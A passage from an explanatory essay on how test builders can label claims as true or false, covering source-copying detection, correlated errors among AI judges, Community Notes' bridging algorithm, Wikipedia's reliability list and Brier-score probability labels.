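The method assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose A is right 95% of the time and B 80%, but C copies B. B and C always agree, so they win every majority vote. The method therefore estimates their accuracy at 100% and A's at only 77%, which is how often A agrees with them ($0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20$). Further rounds can't correct this, because each one measures accuracy against the answers B and C share. The labels end up 80% right, when following A would have made them 95% right.

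In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) look for copying between sources by examining the mistakes they share. A question such as "Where does this researcher work?" has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often give the same right answer but seldom the same wrong one. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two sources copy a third. A majority vote gets three of the employers wrong. The three linked sources share several false answers, while the other two share only true ones.

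Using this clue requires knowing which answers are false, which is what the algorithm is meant to determine. It therefore estimates copying, truth and accuracy in turn, then repeats the cycle. Dong and colleagues tested it on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer-science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
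|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighing shops by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Allowing for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

The shops that others copied most were mostly large, but a majority vote among them got only 58% of the books right. A test builder who ranked bookshops by prominence would have put some poor sources near the top.

Copying is harder to detect when the only answers are "true" and "false". Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time will both be wrong on 4% of claims. If there is only one possible wrong answer, they will give the same answer on all of those claims. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, they will give the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of all claims, so a shared mistake is much better evidence of copying.

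In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied a related method across the web. They used software to extract 2.8 billion statements about facts such as a person's nationality from more than two billion pages. They then estimated how often each page was right, allowing for the software's mistakes, which were far more common than mistakes on the pages.

Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a site's importance, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also examined 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because the facts extracted from them were trivial, such as the language of Hindi films.

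*Knowledge-Based Trust* still relied partly on an authority. The average squared error of its estimates fell from 0.105 to 0.054 when the researchers used Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the initial accuracies. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, which probably exaggerated the gain. The researchers had no way to detect copying among billions of sources.

Using several AI models as the sources doesn't avoid the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

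$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the models, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when he let them use the right answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such shared errors to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts.

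### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes lets users of the social network X write notes correcting misleading posts and rate other users' notes as helpful or not. It originally relied on majority votes, but in March 2022 it began to require agreement between raters with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

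Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out the formula. The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the user's generosity as a rater. The product $f_u f_n$ is high when the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint, and X displays notes for which it is high. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings, so users don't have to state their politics.

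Suppose 90 people from one side and 10 from the other rate two notes. The first note gets approval from 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, for a total of 82 votes out of 100. The second gets approval from 70% of each group, for a total of 70. The first note would win a simple count, but the algorithm roughly scores each note as if both sides had the same number of raters, so the first gets 50% and the second 70%.

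The notes that X displays seem to be accurate, at least on health. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues run the system for X, but they did not conduct the earlier study.

Coverage is much worse. X displayed only 10% of the 437,396 notes that Chuai and colleagues studied, from late 2022 to mid-2024. About 30% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, partly because people with views opposed to the author's voted them down once they were visible. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear. Before the American elections of November 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election posts it identified (The Straits Times, *X Community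 Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Instagram has a similar system, and its notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site debunked (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026).

The process is also slow. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note on a misleading health post took a median of 10.4 hours to appear and another 7.2 hours to receive a verdict, if it received one. About 88% of health notes never did.

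AI has since increased the supply of notes. In June 2026, an AI writer run by X's own team produced 52% of the notes that raters accepted, according to Miller and colleagues. The team trained parts of it to predict which notes raters will find helpful. This training rewards approval, much as training a model to match a top-ranked source rewards agreement with that source, except that the approval has to come from a divided group of raters.

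A test builder could recruit graders with opposing views and score their labels the same way. Chuai and colleagues cite experiments in which fairly small, politically balanced groups came close to the accuracy of professional fact-checkers. When the method fails, it usually gives no verdict, which harms a test less than a confidently wrong label. But either side can block a true label by rejecting it, and both sides can make the same mistake if, for example, they have read the same wrong health advice.

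### A public list that people can revise

Since 2018, Wikipedia's English-language editors have kept a revisable ranking of the news sites and organisations they argue about most often. Its categories run from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should almost never cite the source. The editors settle the ratings in public discussions, which they archive.

Ratings can depend on the subject and the date. In 2010 the editors considered Fox News biased but generally reliable, and by June 2024 they rated its national coverage of science and politics generally unreliable. They rate the technology site CNET as reliable until October 2020, disputed for the next two years under a new owner, and unreliable since November 2022. They later learned that it was publishing error-filled articles written by AI. A fixed ranking would have kept CNET in the same place throughout.

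Critics say that the list favours the left. In 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative American group, called it a blacklist of conservative outlets. Other critics object that the volunteers are anonymous. After the editors rated the Anti-Defamation League generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in 2024, more than 40 Jewish organisations protested. The decision was hardly hasty, since 120 editors had discussed it over two months, but those editors may still share a point of view. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found that editors sympathetic to conspiracy theories and pseudoscience grew discontented and left as Wikipedia took firmer positions. Their departure probably made the articles more accurate, but the editors who remain are also less likely to question the ratings.

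The list doesn't help much when two reliable sources disagree, because it doesn't rank sources within a category. According to its guidance, a good rating is not advance approval of everything an outlet publishes. A test builder could use a similar list to exclude the worst sources, then weigh the rest claim by claim.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A test can also ask models how likely each claim is to be true. The squared penalty from the discussion of training, averaged over all $N$ claims, is called the Brier score:

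$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

As before, $q$ is the stated probability and $y$ the label, here for each claim $i$. Lower scores are better. If a label flips from true to false, two models that both leaned towards "true" fare very differently:

| Stated probability | Penalty before the flip | Penalty after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

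On a test that only counts right and wrong answers, both models would lose the point. The Brier score penalizes the cautious model less, which is fair if the evidence was weak, as it was on airborne spread in March 2020. But if the flip is a mistake, the model that was rightly 95% sure still gets the larger penalty.

Builders should also report calibration, but not on its own. About 12% of the true-or-false claims in FactCheckQA are true, so a model that gave every claim a 12% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true claims from false ones. Its Brier score (lower is better) would be about 0.106, while a model that always said 5% or 95% and was right 95% of the time would score 0.0475.

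The label can be a probability too. If a claim has a probability $p$ of being true, a model that says $q$ can expect a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second part is the same for every model, so a builder can drop it and grade on $(q-p)^2$. In the survey of 168 specialists, the average probability that COVID-19 came from a research accident was 21%. With that as the label, an answer of 20% would get a penalty of 0.0001, "certainly not" would get 0.044, and "certainly" would get 0.62. The builder no longer has to call the claim true or false, but she has to decide whose probability to use.

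Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, could supply some of these numbers. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also recheck an old ruling when a market's price changes suddenly. But markets need an event that settles the bets, and the question of where COVID-19 came from may never have one. For questions that evaluators can't settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise only overconfident answers. They acknowledge that models might then add caveats to everything, but expect developers to avoid this because it would annoy users.

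### Matching methods to claims

No single method suits a whole test. This is how a builder might divide the work:

| Kind of claim | Suitable methods | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Settled facts, such as a capital city | Any reliable source, with spot checks; estimated accuracies for large sets with many independent sources | Very little per claim |
| Technical claims | Proofs, code, calculations or experiments; adjusted ratings where these are impossible | Specialists' time |
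| Breaking news | A revisable list to exclude bad sources, then probability labels with a date for review | Labels that expire, or a delay until the facts are clear |
| Contested claims | Adjusted ratings with written reasons, graders from opposed groups, and probability labels | Hours of work per claim, and some claims left without a verdict |

Each of these methods still relies on something that could be wrong, but some make mistakes easier to find. A grader who doubts a calculation can repeat it, and one who doubts an adjusted rating can challenge the written reason for it. Wikipedia's editors can reopen a discussion, though mostly the same people will take part. Additional ratings can remove a bad note from X, but they also remove good ones.

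Errors are hardest to correct with Dawid and Skene's method. If most of the sources share an error, adding more claims from the same sources only makes the builder more confident in it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in measuring doubt by how much a panel's votes differ, since a unanimous panel looks equally certain whether it is right or wrong. Probability labels have a different weakness, which is that the builder can't use a forecast that never resolves to check whether the forecasters were badly calibrated.

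A test builder can estimate a labeling method's accuracy by trying it on claims she has checked directly. If the method labels 90 of 100 such claims correctly, its accuracy on similar claims is probably between about 84% and 96%. The estimate may not hold for contested claims, which are usually the ones she can't check directly.
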